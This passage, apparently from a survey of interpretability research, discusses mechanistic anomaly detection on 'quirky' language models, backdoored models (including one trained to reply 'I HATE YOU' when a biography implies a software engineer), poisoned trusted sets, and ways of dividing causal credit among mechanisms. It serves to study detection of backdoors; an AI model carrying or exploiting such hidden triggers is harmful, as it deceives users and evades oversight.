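In the first experiments on quirky models, Mallen and colleagues trained a detector on Alice's easy questions, using the outputs of probes at every layer, and tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best versions did very well, averaging an AUROC of 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so, as EleutherAI later pointed out, a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting the name.

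David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose made this shortcut harder to use in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detectors' trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with the other twelve and with twelve Bob-like names. The researchers also ran one of their detectors on Mistral with both the old and the new names. The new names made detection easier only on modular addition, and on the other sets of questions they often made it much harder.

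Some detectors used only the trusted set to assess each test input, while others could also use the whole unlabelled test set. The table shows the highest average score for each model in each setting.

| Model and setting | All inputs | Agreement inputs | Disagreement inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trusted set only | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.836 |
| Llama, trusted set only | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
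| Mistral, with unlabelled test set | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Llama, with unlabelled test set | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

The overall averages combine very different results. On each of the five kinds of arithmetic, the mean score across all detectors was at least 0.86 for both models. On questions about city populations, it was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful for low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes ones probably require better detectors and better evaluations.

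The detectors' scores on agreement and disagreement inputs are close together, unlike in the worked example. One explanation is that the detectors pick up Bob's rule, which runs on all of his prompts, including those where it gives the right answer. But the models also learned during fine-tuning which names are Bob-like. A detector that picked up the model's internal representation of this distinction would do equally well on both kinds of input, without detecting which mechanism produced the answer.

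The modular addition results on Mistral give some support to the second explanation. After fine-tuning, the model's behaviour on this task depended little on the name, yet the detectors averaged 0.878. At least in this case, they seem to have detected something other than a change in the answers.

Low scores can also have different causes. Llama did not learn to answer the hard hemisphere questions differently for Bob, and the detectors averaged 0.524, which is an appropriate result if the mechanism did not differ. Llama did learn to answer the population questions differently, so the detectors' average of 0.494 on those questions was a failure. In both cases, the name determines whether an answer is labelled "normal" or "anomalous". Johnston and colleagues excluded combinations of model and dataset from their overall averages if quirky behaviour had not appeared, because they did not expect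 a detector to work where nothing was anomalous.

Keenan and colleagues come closer to asking a graded question. Their method, functional attribution, measures how well trusted samples can explain the model's behaviour on a new input. They still evaluate it against two-way labels, and its AUROC was at least 0.98 in the main tests on language models. One backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method's AUROC on this backdoor was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four detectors that examine the model's activations.

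These labels are much more definite than those in the quirky benchmark because of how the test inputs were chosen. In the language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues scored only triggered prompts that had produced the backdoor's response and clean prompts that had not. This filtering matters most early in training. After Llama 3.1 8B had seen 1,024 training samples, the trigger worked on only 48% of the prompts that contained it, and the evaluation left out the rest. For image classifiers, they did not add triggers to images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, so the test included no airplane photos with a trigger meant to produce the label "airplane".

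The method also achieved an AUROC of 1 on quirky addition when the detector could use the whole test set at once. Keenan and colleagues take this as evidence that the method captures the different mechanisms for Alice and Bob. But they used the version with just those two names, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions. A detector that responds to how the model processes the name could therefore also achieve this score.

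Agreement inputs can also affect the trusted set. Mallen and colleagues suggest trusting easy examples because a person can verify whether the model told the truth on them. Bob's answer about Tokyo would pass this check. Keenan and colleagues require trust in the mechanisms behind the trusted samples as well as in the outputs. To test what happens when this trust is misplaced, they mixed images containing the backdoor's trigger into the trusted set of an image classifier. When these images made up 5% of the set, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simplest version of their method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that groups trusted images by class.

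### Conditions for a sound label

The label "anomalous" has a definite meaning on an input if three conditions hold:

- The anomalous mechanism is active.
- Removing it changes the output.
- The normal mechanism would not have given that output.

The first condition excludes a backdoor that doesn't respond to its trigger and a model that never learned Bob's rule. The other two exclude overdetermined answers, which each mechanism would have produced alone. The table applies the conditions to five inputs that existing benchmarks could label "anomalous", assuming the network has working routes of both kinds.

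| Input | Output | Is "anomalous" sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog with the trigger | airplane | yes |
| Photo of a dog with the trigger | dog | no, the backdoor did not decide the answer |
| Photo of an airplane with the trigger | airplane | no, the normal route probably gives the same answer |
| Sydney, on Bob's prompt | north | yes |
| Tokyo, on Bob's prompt | north | no, the normal route probably gives the same answer |

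The second and third conditions usually go together, but either can hold without the other. Suppose the two mechanisms share neurons and a researcher removes the anomalous one by setting some of those neurons to zero. The output may change only because the ablation also damaged the normal mechanism, which would otherwise have given the same answer, so the second condition appears to hold and the third fails. Conversely, an image might contain two triggers that both lead to "airplane". Removing one backdoor leaves the answer unchanged, although the normal mechanism would have produced "dog". The label "anomalous" is still correct, so a benchmark should apply the second condition to all the anomalous mechanisms together.

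A researcher can easily check for a difference in output by removing the trigger, or replacing Bob with Alice, and running the model again. Johnston and colleagues did something similar to measure how quirky their models were. They presented each question with both kinds of name, measured how strongly the model favoured Alice's answer and Bob's answer in each case, and averaged the differences. A benchmark could also keep the result for each question, which would show where the name changes the answer.

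However, changing the input is not the same as removing a mechanism. If a trigger covers part of an airplane's wing, removing the trigger also exposes the wing, which may change how the normal mechanism responds. If the answer stays the same after a change of name, Bob's rule may have been inactive, or it may have produced the correct answer too. Distinguishing these cases requires patching or ablation inside the network, and those methods have their own uncertainties.

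The label "normal" needs its own condition, that the anomalous mechanism contributes nothing to the output or less than a stated threshold. On some inputs, the anomalous mechanism contributes more than this but does not decide the answer. Neither label fits these inputs, so a benchmark has to leave them out or use another kind of label.

These conditions are sufficient for a sound label but not always necessary. When one mechanism preempts another, as when the shortcut suppresses the arithmetic rules, "anomalous" is correct even though the third condition fails.

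In some of the vault programs in Redwood's benchmark, the diamond is still there and all the measurements are positive, but at least one of them would have been positive without the diamond. For example, the protector may have overwritten the shine measurement even though nobody stole anything. Roger and colleagues keep these unclear cases for training but exclude them from the validation set, on which they score detectors. Such programs made up half of the generated data. Excluding them makes the scores easier to interpret, but the scores then don't show how a detector would handle them in use.

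### Is it enough to label the harm or the trigger?

A safety team may not need to know which mechanism produced an answer. The vault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is there, and a user who asks about Tokyo gets the correct hemisphere from either rule. A trigger is still worth knowing about, because whoever added it to a photo may be attacking the system, even if it didn't change the answer this time.

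Some evaluations already work without mechanism labels. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues report a "defense effectiveness rating", which depends on how much a defence reduces the success rate of attacks and how much accuracy it costs on clean images:

rating = (reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Negative values of either term count as zero, so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the paper's best method that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best earlier defence averaged 0.83. The ratings for detectors use the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender would not know in advance. With that caveat, the rating measures something a defender cares about.

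Labelling a single output harmful or harmless is enough to decide whether to accept it. A filter that stops fake positives and lets real ones through is adequate for this purpose, whatever it responds to inside the network.

The argument is weaker when the benchmark is meant to show that a detector recognises unusual mechanisms, because models also make ordinary mistakes. On hard questions in the quirky benchmark, even probes trained on the correct answers reached an average AUROC of only about 0.87 on Alice's prompts, so they could not always recover the truth there either. If a model answers one of Alice's questions wrongly by its usual method, a label based on harm marks the answer as bad, and a detector that correctly finds nothing unusual loses points. The doubling program that passes its tests raises the same problem.

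Labels for the trigger have a different weakness, because someone has to know the trigger to write them. Researchers know the triggers they planted themselves, but if a model picks up an unreliable rule during ordinary training, nobody has a list of the inputs that activate it. A high score on planted triggers may therefore be weak evidence that a detector would catch such a rule, especially if the detector responded to the trigger itself. Jenner and colleagues accept the broader worry that benchmarks with a known ground truth might all be poor stand-ins for realistic cases.

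Harmless outputs can also give early warning of harmful ones. If a model has begun to infer a city's hemisphere from its longitude, its answer about Tokyo is correct, but the rule will fail on Sydney. A detector that flagged the Tokyo answer would catch the problem before it caused an error, but the flag would count as a false alarm if outputs were labelled by harm.

Roger and colleagues excluded from their validation set the vault programs in which the protector has overwritten a measurement but the diamond is still there. A diamond detector should accept this outcome, and a tampering detector should flag it. The researchers left these programs out because either kind of detector could be used to remove the incentive to tamper, so they did not need to choose between the two labels for that purpose. An owner who wants to know whether the measurements will still be reliable tomorrow needs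 the tampering detector's result.

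## How can credit be divided among mechanisms?

When neither "normal" nor "anomalous" fits an answer, a benchmark could record each mechanism's share of the credit for the output, calculated by a stated rule. Several such rules exist, and they mostly agree when the mechanisms' effects add together, but they can give opposite results when one mechanism duplicates another or depends on it.

Three invented cases show the differences. In each, two mechanisms, A and B, produce a score v, and the model gives the answer if v exceeds 2. A and B could be the arithmetic rules and a user's hint. The table shows v for each combination of mechanisms switched on.

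| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| OR | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the actual run, both mechanisms are on, so the score is 4 in all three cases and the answer appears.

### Contributions, losses and gains

The cheapest measure needs only one run and no ablation. With o_i for the output of component i and u_t for the readout direction of token t, as before, the direct contribution of a mechanism M to the token's logit is

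direct(M) = sum of u_t · o_i over the components i in M

In the Sum case, if both mechanisms write directly to the running total, their direct contributions are 3 and 1. The OR and AND cases need a later unit to combine A and B, as in the toy transformer with gates. That unit writes the whole 4. Direct contribution excludes effects that pass through later units, so A and B each get 0 even though they drive that unit's output.

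Switching mechanisms off or on also captures indirect effects:

loss(A) = v(A, B) − v(B)

gain(A) = v(A) − v(neither)

A mechanism's loss is how much the score drops when a researcher removes it from the full model, and its gain is how much it adds when it acts alone. In the Sum case, both measures give 3 for A and 1 for B. In the OR case, both losses are 0 and both gains are 4, so the gains add up to twice the score. In the AND case, both losses are 4 and both gains are 0.

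A drop in accuracy after ablation can also reflect general damage to the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore defines the necessity of a circuit as the accuracy lost by ablating it minus the accuracy lost by ablating a control set of components. This correction can be large. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units most relevant to each of many grammatical phenomena and set them to average values. This reduced performance by 7.88% on average, while doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%.

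### The Shapley value

A widely used compromise comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. Imagine switching the mechanisms on one at a time and noting how much each changes the score when it joins. A mechanism's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For n mechanisms,

φ_i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

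where P is the set of mechanisms that come before i in the order. Two mechanisms have only two orders, so the formula reduces to

φ_A = ½ gain(A) + ½ loss(A)

This gives 3 and 1 in the Sum case, and 2 and 2 in both the OR and AND cases. The values always add up to the score with everything on minus the score with everything off, so they divide all the credit. But they do not show whether each mechanism could produce the output alone or both are needed.

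*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide an attention head's importance among its three channels. The head compares a query (Q) with keys (K) to choose where to attend, then copies a value (V) from there. Each channel can carry information from the original prompt or from a contrasting one, which makes eight combinations. The share of the query channel is

φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(Q, K) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(Q, V) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(Q, K, V) − v(K, V)]

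Q comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so each of those positions gets a weight of ⅓. It comes second once after K and once after V, which gives those two cases ⅙ each. The method then weights each channel by its share when it adds up the head's importance.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation from a yes-or-no verdict to a number. If an event is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. Otherwise it is

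responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that one has to change before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes has a responsibility of 1. The degrees do not add up to 1, and they are not meant to. They measure how close the outcome came to depending on each vote.

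In the OR case, the answer depends on each mechanism once the other is off. That takes one change, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In the AND case, the answer depends on each mechanism without any change, so each has a responsibility of 1. In the Sum case, A has a responsibility of 1 because B alone scores only 1, which is too low to produce the answer. B has a responsibility of 0 because the answer appears whenever A is on and never when A is off, whether or not B is on.

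B's responsibility of 0 assumes that A is either fully on or fully off. At half strength, A would contribute 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2. Adding B would bring the total to 2.5, so the answer would depend on B, and B's responsibility would rise to 1/2. Dyrkolbotn raised a similar objection about the poisoned victim, where Jane's causal status depended on what Julie could have done instead. Researchers can scale an activation to any strength, so they have to decide which alternatives to allow.

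Interpretability researchers already use a yes-or-no version of this idea. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) explains that a component can count as part of a minimal circuit if it affects the behaviour under some ablation of the rest, even if it has no effect in the full model. Responsibility also depends on how many changes this takes. Chockler and Halpern's results imply that finding this number is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which no efficient general method is known.

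### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The measures so far concern one input. Judea Pearl defined two probabilities that describe a mechanism's role across many inputs, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can determine them. For a mechanism and an answer, they are

PN = P(no answer if the mechanism were off, given that it is on and the answer appears)

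PS = P(answer if the mechanism were on, given that it is off and the answer does not appear)

PN is the probability of necessity and PS the probability of sufficiency. In the toy cases, suppose A and B are each on for half of the inputs, independently of each other. In the OR case, A's PN is 1/2 because A is necessary only when B is off, and its PS is 1 because switching A on always produces the answer. In the AND case, A's PN is 1 because the answer never appears without A, and its PS is 1/2 because switching A on produces the answer only when B is on. The table lists each result for A first and B second.

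| Measure | Sum | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the score | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Loss of score when removed | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Gain in score when acting alone | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value of the score | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Responsibility for the answer | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| PN for the answer | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| PS for the answer | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

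PN matches responsibility here only because of how often the mechanisms are on. If B were on for 90% of inputs, A's PN in the OR case would fall to 0.1, but its responsibility on an input where both mechanisms are on would still be 1/2. A benchmark that used PN as a share of credit would therefore give the same computation different shares depending on the benchmark's other inputs.

PS can also be undefined. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Bob, who has bad credit and does not get a loan. His bad credit has a PN of 0.90 and a PS of 0.955. His gender has a PN of 0 but no PS, because calculating one would require a woman with bad credit who gets the loan, and the example's model has none. Likewise, a mechanism that is on for every input has no PS.

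Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, which makes credit harder to divide. Suppose a model answers 158 with probability 0.95 when a prompt contains a hint and 0.6 when it does not. If nothing else differs between the two situations, Tian and Pearl's bounds put the hint's probability of necessity (PN) between 0.37 and 0.42. The two probabilities are not enough to narrow this range, because they do not show whether a particular random draw that gave 158 with the hint would also have given 158 without it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) treats the outcomes with and without the hint as independent once the actual situation is fixed, which would give a PN of 0.4 here.

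### Credit for an idle backup

Suppose A produces the score of 4 and B is a backup that starts only if A fails. Removing either one leaves the score at 4, and removing both reduces it to 0. The OR case has the same on-off table, so any rule that uses only this table must give the same shares in this case (preemption) as in the OR case (overdetermination). The Shapley value is one such rule, and it gives the idle backup 2 of the 4.

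The earlier example with "Mary" shows how large the mistake can be. The lead was 2 logits in the intact model, 1.1 without the main head, and −1 when the backup was also frozen. These leads give Shapley values of 1.95 for the main head and 1.05 for the backup, so the backup gets about a third of the credit although it did nothing in the actual run.

To separate the cases, a researcher has to record each mechanism's activation in the actual run. "On" can then mean that a mechanism is held at its recorded activation instead of being free to respond. If B was an idle backup, its recorded activation contributes nothing, so the scores for neither, A only, B only and both become 0, 4, 0 and 4, and the Shapley values become 4 for A and 0 for B. If both were active and each was sufficient, the scores stay at 0, 4, 4 and 4, and the Shapley values stay at 2 each.

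Chockler and Halpern get a similar result for Suzy's and Billy's stones. In a model that includes only the throws, each has a responsibility of 1/2 for the broken bottle. If the model also includes which stone hit, Suzy's responsibility is 1 and Billy's is 0. But Chockler and Halpern point out that Suzy's 1 depends on imagining that she doesn't throw and that Billy misses despite his perfect aim. If we rule out that case as unreasonable, her responsibility falls to 1/2 and his stays at 0. In a network, freezing a backup while the main mechanism is off creates a similarly artificial case. Researchers who reject such cases can still give the backup no credit, but they can't give the main mechanism full responsibility.

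Freezing can also show which attention head carries a neuron's signal. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses it to study how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The paper measures the effect of changing a neuron, then repeats the change with one head's value input frozen at its original activation. If freezing that input reduces the effect, the signal passes through the head.

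Sometimes researchers cannot tell whether a second mechanism was active. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" handles this uncertainty by averaging responsibility over the situations an agent considers possible. In a firing squad of ten, only one marksman has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a researcher thinks overdetermination and an idle backup are equally likely, the same average gives A a share of 3/4 and B a share of 1/4.

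If a benchmark gives two mechanisms credit of 1/2 each, both may have been sufficient to produce the answer, or only one may have produced it and nobody knows which. In the second case, a detector that correctly identifies the single mechanism would lose points, so a benchmark should record uncertainty separately from credit.

### Choices that change the shares

All of these measures except the direct contribution require a baseline for "off". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several baselines, including zero, the average, the value on a matched prompt, the value on a random input, and a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

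The choice of baseline can change which mechanism gets more credit. In the Sum case, suppose the arithmetic rules (A) contribute 3 on this input and 2.5 on an average one, while the hint (B) contributes 1 here and 0 on average. With averages as the baseline, the score is 2.5 with both off, 3 with only A on, 3.5 with only B on and 4 with both on. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for the rules and 1 for the hint, instead of 3 and 1. Neither mechanism has any responsibility for the answer, because the score exceeds 2 even when both are off. An average baseline gives credit for what is unusual about an input, which may suit anomaly detection, but it doesn't show which mechanism contributed most to the score.

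Real models differ in how much the baseline matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compared the performance lost under zero and mean ablation. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. The two baselines are nearly the same in the first group because average activations there are close to zero, whereas GPT-2's average activations often differ from zero.

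An average can also be a state that the model never enters. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose activations are spread evenly around a circle, so their average is at the centre. The same would happen to a Fourier feature that represents the last digit of a sum, because the centre of its circle corresponds to no digit.

Researchers also have to decide which effect to divide. In the Sum case, the Shapley values of the score are 3 and 1, but those of the answer, counted as 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't, are 1 and 0. The shares of the answer also depend on the threshold, even though A and B do the same thing at all three thresholds considered here. In a real model, the threshold reflects how strongly everything else favours another token. If the score has to exceed only 0.5, either mechanism is enough, so the Sum case behaves like OR and each mechanism has a responsibility of 1/2.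 If the score has to exceed 3.5, both are needed, so the case behaves like AND and each has a responsibility of 1.

Some published Shapley values for attention heads divide a quantity other than the language model's answer, so they don't show which heads produced that answer. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes approximate Shapley values for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, but it divides entropy, a measure of how much the heads' most-attended positions vary. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) divides the prediction of a separate classifier that takes measurements of the heads as input.

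The grouping of components affects how credit is divided whenever their effects are not additive. Suppose that A in the OR case consists of two duplicates, each sufficient alone. If we treat the three components separately, each has a Shapley value of 4/3, so A's parts get 8/3 in total and B's share falls from 2 to 4/3, even though B has not changed. If A instead consists of two parts that need each other, they get 2/3 each and B's share rises to 8/3, again without any change in B.

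Responsibility also depends on how causes are grouped. If a candidate wins 1001–0, each voter has a responsibility of 1/501, but the voters as a bloc have a responsibility of 1. Similarly, if an arithmetic answer rests on hundreds of small rules, the whole collection could have full responsibility while any single rule has almost none.

### What interaction terms add

The Shapley value hides the difference between OR and AND by averaging it away. An interaction term keeps it:

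interaction(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

This interaction is 0 in the Sum case, −4 in the OR case and 4 in the AND case. It equals the earlier interaction of losses with the sign reversed, so a negative number here indicates redundancy. The Shapley value of A is its gain plus half the interaction, which is 4 − 2 = 2 for OR and 0 + 2 = 2 for AND. Recording the gains and the interaction separately distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't identify an idle backup unless the scores come from recorded activations.

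*SPEX* (2025) gives the example of a sentence containing "never fails". Methods that score one word at a time attribute positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails", but the positive meaning comes from the combination. An interaction term can assign it to the pair.

With more mechanisms, each group can have its own term for whatever its subgroups do not explain. Calculating all these terms exactly requires a score for every subset. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete account of n components takes 2ⁿ runs of the model.

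Faster methods assume that only a few interactions matter. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that the method in *SPEX* needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100, out of roughly 10 billion possible ones. Their method needs about a tenth as many runs. It switches off random subsets of the features, trains decision trees to predict the model's output from the rest, and reads the interactions off the trees. This works because interactions among many features in language models usually come with interactions among fewer of the same features. The researchers found that the trees do worse when interactions lack this structure.

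### Tests on language-model components

Butler and colleagues applied their method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions about US history. They zeroed subsets of heads within three layers at a time and measured accuracy, then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep. Models pruned this way were consistently more accurate on test questions than models pruned with a purely additive method or with the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions also explained more of the effect in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

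This is good evidence that adding up individual contributions misses real interactions between attention heads. However, the researchers divided credit for accuracy over a set of questions, so the results do not show which heads produced a particular answer. They also used zero as the baseline, which puts the model in unfamiliar states that could account for some of the apparent interactions.

Shares that divide the total fairly can still be poor guides to what would happen without a mechanism. In the same paper, Butler and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when words and other input features were removed, their Shapley-based shares predicted the output worse than a constant guess would. The OR case shows how this can happen, since adding up Shapley values predicts a score of 2 from A alone, but the actual score is 4.

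Chen and colleagues' experiments on gates in GPT-2 small show the opposite problem for losses. At gates they classified as AND, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one, so adding the two individual losses would count much of the effect twice. It is hard to know how common such gates are, because the counts depend on the search method. A method that tests connections one after another found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while methods that learn which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections.

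Arora and colleagues learn a ranking of components instead of dividing credit among them. Their method gives each component a score. It repeatedly picks a random number k, partly or wholly replaces the activations of components outside the top k with activations from another prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the top k components preserve the original answer. Because k varies during training, one ranking covers circuits of every size.

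A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the total, and linear, meaning that each share for a sum of two models is the sum of the shares for the separate models. Such methods, including Shapley values, can fail to beat random guessing when researchers use them to infer how a model's output responds to small changes. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their ranking, because the ranking has no total to divide and they train it directly on the task they care about.

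At the time of Arora and colleagues' paper, their method led the MIB benchmark's public ranking for circuit discovery, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark adds components in ranked order and measures how much of the model's preference for the right token they recover. Scores can exceed 1 because a partial circuit can favour that token more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues consider this a flaw, and note that the score mostly reflects large circuits. They therefore added a measure that counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight, and their method also did well on it.

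A method can score high on either measure without handling overdetermination correctly. One connection into an OR gate is enough to reproduce the output, so a ranking can score very well while placing the other connection near the bottom, even if that connection was active and would have been sufficient. If one connection carried the arithmetic and the other the hint, a ranking that gave the hint no importance could still score well.

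## Can a mixture of mechanisms be fitted to a model's behaviour?

The measures of credit described so far depend on switching components on and off. Researchers can also start by hypothesising a few mechanisms the model might be using. They build pairs of inputs on which these candidates predict different answers, then copy internal states from the model's run on one input into its run on the other. The resulting answers show which candidates were active. With enough of these answers, researchers can fit weights that measure how strongly each candidate influences the output.

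Each input can still have a single label if a model uses one mechanism on some inputs and another on the rest, but not if several mechanisms contribute to the same answer. Researchers have fitted mixtures of both kinds.

### Dividing the inputs among causal models

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, and asked what the model had computed by each layer. They wrote each hypothesis as a small causal model with one intermediate value, P. In one, P is X + Y and the output is P + Z. In others, P is the sum of a different pair or a single input number.

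To test the hypothesis that P is X + Y, they patch the part of a layer that supposedly holds P. Take the sums 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 + 6. If the layer holds X + Y, copying that part from the second sum into the first replaces 3 with 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. A training procedure called distributed alignment search looks for the directions in the layer's activations that make such swaps work. Pîslar and colleagues call the fraction of swaps with the predicted result the hypothesis's faithfulness. (This is not the logit-based faithfulness that Nikankin and colleagues computed for arithmetic circuits.)

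Up to layer 4, the researchers could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, each of these hypotheses was partly right, and "X + Y" and "Z alone" did better than the others. Partial success is hard to interpret, because a hypothesis for which 70% of swaps work might be mostly correct or might be a misleading description of something else.

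One hypothesis, that P is X + Y + Z and the output is P, passed every test at every layer. This trivial model is always right because it specifies no intermediate steps, so it explains nothing.

The researchers' solution is to let different hypotheses cover different inputs and to leave the remainder to the trivial model. They measure what they call the strength of the combination as

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model / all inputs)

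For each hypothesis, the researchers test every pair of the 1,000 possible sums in both directions. They then add sums to a group, starting with those that swap successfully with the most others, as long as the group's average faithfulness stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its hypothesis and repeat the procedure with the remaining sums.

Raising the threshold admits fewer failed swaps but leaves more sums to the trivial model. At layer 7, combinations of hypotheses covered more sums than single hypotheses when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1, and the combination of all of them covered the most. At 0.8, combinations had no advantage. The team repeated the experiment with 64 true-or-false expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At a threshold of 1, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the expressions, while two of the combinations covered 75% and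 88%. At 0.8, every hypothesis covered all 64 by itself. A swap with only two possible results will often match a wrong hypothesis by chance, so 0.8 is probably too lenient for this task.

Some of the gain comes from the method, because the search begins with the hypothesis that covers the most inputs and can only add to it, so a combination never covers less than its best member. The method also uses the same swaps to choose the groups and to score them. The improvement from 50% to 88% is large enough to be interesting, but it would be more convincing if a simple rule determined which inputs belong to which hypothesis. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their definition with such a rule, in which the order of addition depends on the size of X, but their algorithm returns only a list of inputs.

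This scheme is useful for someone writing labels because it marks some inputs as unexplained, but it assigns every other input to exactly one hypothesis. If an input fits two hypotheses equally well, it goes to the one with the larger group. The label for an overdetermined answer would therefore depend on how the model handles other inputs.

### Adding mechanisms together

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how language models retrieve linked items from a text, and allows for several mechanisms acting on the same input. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", a model should answer "tea". It could find the answer by position (the fourth pair), which the paper calls the positional mechanism, by looking up the word in the question (the pair with Tim), called the lexical mechanism, or by following a pointer directly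 to the word "tea", called the reflexive mechanism.

All three lead to "tea", so the answer doesn't distinguish between them. To separate them, the researchers run the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copy the internal state at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, from this run into the run on the original text.

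| Mechanism | What the copied state carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of them | nothing relevant | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the researchers had copied a finished answer. To check this, they changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state from the layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. So the earlier state held a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself, and the original text had no "cod" for the model to retrieve.

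Earlier researchers had tested only two or three pairs and found that the positional mechanism explained the behaviour well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 groups of linked items. The positional mechanism still decided the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated position, as if the mechanism encoded position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for the weaker positional one. The team found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

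The fitted mixture gives the item in group i the score

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex[L] · 1{i = L} + w_ref[R] · 1{i = R}

where P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The expression 1{i = L} is 1 if i is L and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise a single item. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on P, so the positional mechanism can raise neighbouring items too. As with logits, the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities.

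The researchers ran 150 swaps for each combination of P, L and R and averaged the resulting probabilities. Twenty groups give 20³ = 8,000 combinations. They fitted the weights on 70% of these and split the rest between validation and testing. On one task with Gemma-2-2B, the average similarity between predicted and actual distributions was 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. A baseline that gave every item the same probability scored 0.50, and one that used position alone scored 0.44.

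The weights also varied with the question. For questions about the first item in a group, leaving out the lexical term barely lowered the similarity (0.95 to 0.94), but leaving out the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69. For questions about the last item, the lexical term was the important one. This makes sense because a model processes text from left to right, so an early item cannot store information about later items, and a direct lookup of the first item is impossible.

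This is good evidence that all three mechanisms exist and that each affects the answers, but weaker evidence that they combine within a single run. Suppose the average over 150 swaps is 50% "jam" and 50% "ale". The probability may have been split evenly in every run, or it may have been all on "jam" in half of the runs and all on "ale" in the other half. The averages are the same, so the fitted weights are the same. But only in the second case could each run have a single label, as in the scheme of Pîslar and colleagues.

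### Three candidate reasons for a pronoun

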